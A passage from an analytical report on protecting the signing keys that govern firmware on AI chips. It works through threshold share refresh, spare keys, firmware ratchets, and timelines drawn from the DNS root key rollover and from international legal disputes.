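The straight line from the previous section shows how the remaining sites can change their shares without changing the key. The key is 7, the three shares are 11, 15 and 19, and any two of them are enough to sign. Suppose someone seizes site 3, which holds the 19. Sites 1 and 2 each draw a random line that starts at zero on the vertical axis. Site 1's line rises by 2 at each step, so site 1 adds 2 to its own share and tells site 2 to add 4. Site 2's line rises by 1 at each step, so site 2 tells site 1 to add 1 and adds 2 to its own share. The new shares are 14 and 21. Doubling the first and subtracting the second still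 gives 7, because neither new line changed the height at the axis.

The captured share, 19, is no longer on the line. Combining it with the new share, 14, would give the wrong key, 11.5. The chips need no change because the public key stays the same.

The computers need only seconds for this, but officers have to activate the modules at every remaining site, so a few days seems realistic. They should hurry, because nobody outside can tell how long the captor will need to extract the share. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* reports that nobody has publicly broken the Level 4 modules now on sale, although somebody broke an older IBM model. It adds that it is unclear how well the current modules would resist an attack by a state.

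Refreshing the shares takes little enough effort that the other sites can do it on mere suspicion. If the alarm was false, they can issue a new share to the excluded site after inspectors have checked it. Refreshing also removes much of a host's leverage when it locks the staff out to bargain. Iran could bargain with the IAEA's recordings because the agency had no other copy, but a share that the other sites have already replaced is worthless to both the host and the international body.

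### What refreshing cannot repair

At least five sites must take part in the refresh, because any site that misses it is left with a share that no longer works. If three of the seven sites are lost, the other four can neither sign nor make new shares. The 1995 scheme also assumes that a majority of the holders are honest in each round.

The remaining sites must erase their old shares, including every backup. A captor with one old share needs four more from the same period to use the key, and a forgotten backup would supply one of them, just as seizing a second site would.

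Refreshing the shares doesn't help against an attacker who secretly controls a site during the refresh, since that attacker receives the new share too. It also fails once someone has five shares from the same period, because they can calculate the key, and dividing a known key again doesn't protect it. Seizing a site could give a state its fifth share if it had secretly copied four others since the last refresh. The custodian body could not rule this out, but routine refreshes make it less likely.

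If the chips check several separate keys, as in the approver scheme, there is nothing to refresh, and a stolen key works until the chips stop accepting it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* explains that an update can change the list of authorized signers. But if every approver must sign every update, removing a captured key requires a signature from that same key. The rule for removing a key would therefore have to require one fewer signature, which means the other approvers could also expel a member they disliked.

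### Replacing the public key in chips already sold

If the key itself is stolen or lost, the chips have to start trusting a new one. The obvious method is to use the old key to sign an instruction naming the new one. This is reliable only while the old key is safe, because a thief could sign a competing instruction, and if the key is lost, nobody can sign one.

The Internet's root key has the same weakness. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025), a lost root key can't be revoked or replaced automatically, so the people who run resolvers should install the new one by hand. Chip owners can't be allowed to install keys by hand, because an owner who could choose the key would no longer be bound by the rules.

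Chipmakers therefore have to prepare for the loss of a site when they make the chips. Each chip could store two or three spare public keys, each with a fuse that permanently disables the key when blown. Some embedded processors already work this way. The custodian body would jointly generate the spare key pairs before the first chip was sold. It would keep the shares of the spare private keys in other countries, in modules from other makers, because spares stored in the same vaults as the main key would be lost in the same raids. But each spare is another target, since anyone who collected enough of its shares could take over every chip.

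Making chips wait before they accept a successor key would give some protection against a thief who has stolen the current one. DNS resolvers that update themselves accept a new root key only after it has appeared, validly signed, for at least 30 days, according to APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026). They drop the new key if it disappears from the signed list during that time, so the legitimate operator has a chance to object. With chips, the operator could use a spare key to cancel the change, but a chip that never received the cancellation would still switch to the thief's key.

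Chips without an Internet connection can still receive a new key. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that licences and updates can arrive by any channel, including a *data diode*, a device that lets data flow in only one direction. If firmware expires every three months, an honest owner has to load new firmware at least that often, and the new key can come with it.

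A dishonest owner could try to go back to firmware that trusts the stolen key. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes the usual defence, a ratchet that stores the lowest permitted version number and only lets that number increase. This protects chips that have already switched to firmware that rejects the stolen key. An owner who works with the thief would never switch, and would load forged updates instead. Other chips could be designed not to work with chips that haven't switched. Aarne and Petrie suggest a similar measure, in which updated chips wouldn't share advanced models with chips that can't prove they run recent firmware. This would isolate a small number of chips, but it wouldn't isolate a state that has a data centre full of them.

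### How long the root key replacement is taking

The Internet's root key is now going through a planned replacement, its second. Nobody has stolen or lost the old key, so the timetable shows how long a careful replacement takes under good conditions. The dates come from IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* and, for the last row, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 April 2024 | PTI generates the new key |
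| 11 January 2025 | The new public key appears in the root zone |
| 10 February 2025 | Resolvers that update themselves begin to trust it |
| 11 October 2026 | The new key takes over the signing |
| 11 January 2027 | Planned revocation of the old key |
| 22 March 2027 | Planned removal of the old key from the root zone |
| 29 April 2027 | Planned deletion of the old private key |

The October switch happened on schedule, and ICANN's *Root Zone KSK Rollover* reports no sign of widespread disruption. Four days later, ICANN said it had heard that some systems were affected and was assessing whether the switch was the cause, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) by JPRS, Japan's domain registry.

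Almost two and a half years passed between creating the new key and first using it for a routine signature. Much of that delay was due to caution. Verisign and ICANN can see which keys some resolvers trust. Wessels and Arends (2026) report in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* that most of these resolvers added the new key as soon as the 30 days were up, and more than 95% had it after about 500 days. But some can take far longer to update, and about 3.5% still trust the original key, which was revoked in 2019. If the same proportion of a million AI chips missed a replacement, a thief with the old key could still control 35,000 of them.

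The change was also about five years late. ICANN had planned it for 2021, but the volunteers could not travel during the pandemic, according to *Root KSK Rollover 2026* (Arends, 2026). ICANN then generated a key in 2023 but abandoned it because the manufacturer had stopped supporting the modules. A hostile government could deliberately cause either kind of delay by refusing visas or stopping a supplier.

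Changing the type of signature takes even longer. A proposal announced by Pavez, who manages the root's cryptographic keys, would create a key of a new type in 2027 and retire the old type by 2030. Both keys would be in the root zone for about two years, according to ICANN (2026).

In an emergency, IANA aims to publish an interim key within 48 hours, give resolver operators at least 30 days' notice, and create a permanent key at a ceremony within 90 days. If the old key is lost, Verisign should have at least 33 days of signatures left when PTI discovers the loss. Publishing the interim key and giving the minimum notice would take up to 32 days, which leaves one day to spare. If PTI can't reach the two American vaults, staff would make the interim key in another module elsewhere, under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025).

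### Which deadline comes first?

In this example, the raid takes place on 1 March, and the chips stop working when their current firmware expires on 1 April. The table shows how each process would progress if it started on 1 March and moved at the pace of the earlier cases.

| Event | Pace taken from | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The remaining sites refresh their shares | A rough estimate of one week | 8 March |
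| The firmware expires | A three-month lifetime with one month left | 1 April |
| Chips switch to a spare key | IANA's emergency plan | 2 April |
| World court gives an advisory opinion | PLO mission, 1988 | 25 April |
| National court rules | PLO mission, 1988 | 9 June |
| All three arbitrators are in place | OPCW agreement, if the host stalls | 1 July |
| All three arbitrators are in place | International Criminal Court agreement, if the host stalls | 1 October |
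| World court gives an advisory opinion | UNRWA, 2024–25 | January |
| Chips switch to a new key in a planned change | Root key, 2024–26 | August, two years later |

If the body has lost only one site, the expiry date is not a threat, because the other six can refresh their shares and sign the next update in March, however long the legal dispute lasts.

If it has lost three, refreshing is impossible and the firmware expires before anything else can help. The emergency switch to spare keys would come a day too late, and even the quickest legal remedy would come more than three weeks too late. Chips could switch sooner if the spare keys had no waiting period, but then a thief with a spare key could act just as fast.

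The body could give itself more time by signing earlier. If it signed a new three-month update every month, and owners installed each one promptly, the chips could run for at least two more months whenever a crisis began. The spare key would then be in use about four weeks before the chips stopped.

### Stored extensions and reserve sites

Whenever the sites signed an update, they could also sign a three-month extension of the same version and lock it away, much as PTI can make extra root signatures and store them until they are due. If the body lost three sites in March, it could release the extension and keep the chips running until 1 July. That is ample time to bring in a spare key, and perhaps enough for a national court. It would not be enough for arbitration on the OPCW's terms, because a stalling host could delay the appointment of the last arbitrator until that day.

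A stored extension is a finished signature, so anyone who steals it can use it. A chip owner could then secretly stay on old rules, which is the abuse Aarne and Petrie worry about, but only for three months. The ratchet would also stop chips that had already installed the newer version from going back. The risk seems acceptable if chips would otherwise shut down worldwide, but there is no reason to take it if they keep running when their firmware lapses.

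The separate extension key from the previous section, which needs only three of the seven shares, would serve the same purpose without leaving a finished signature to steal.

Neither kind of extension replaces the lost site. After one seizure and a refresh, the body needs five of its six remaining sites, so losing two more would stop it from signing. It could lower the threshold to four, but that would make forging easier. The body could avoid this choice by keeping a reserve site, an eighth vault with trained officers, an empty module and a headquarters agreement already in force. Each remaining site would send the reserve site a disguised number, and the new module could use these numbers to calculate its own share but not any other site's.

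Without a reserve, the body would have to find and negotiate with a new host, which could easily take two years. If each site has a 5% risk of capture over ten years, as in the earlier example, its risk over two years is about 1%. The chance of losing at least two of the remaining six sites in those two years is about 0.15%, compared with about 0.003% for losing at least three of seven. Both figures are probably too low, because the crisis that took the first site may well spread to others.

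Making a new share requires at least five working shares, so a reserve site is useless after the third loss. The custodian body should give the reserve site a new share after the first loss, without waiting to see whether anyone can recover the old site.
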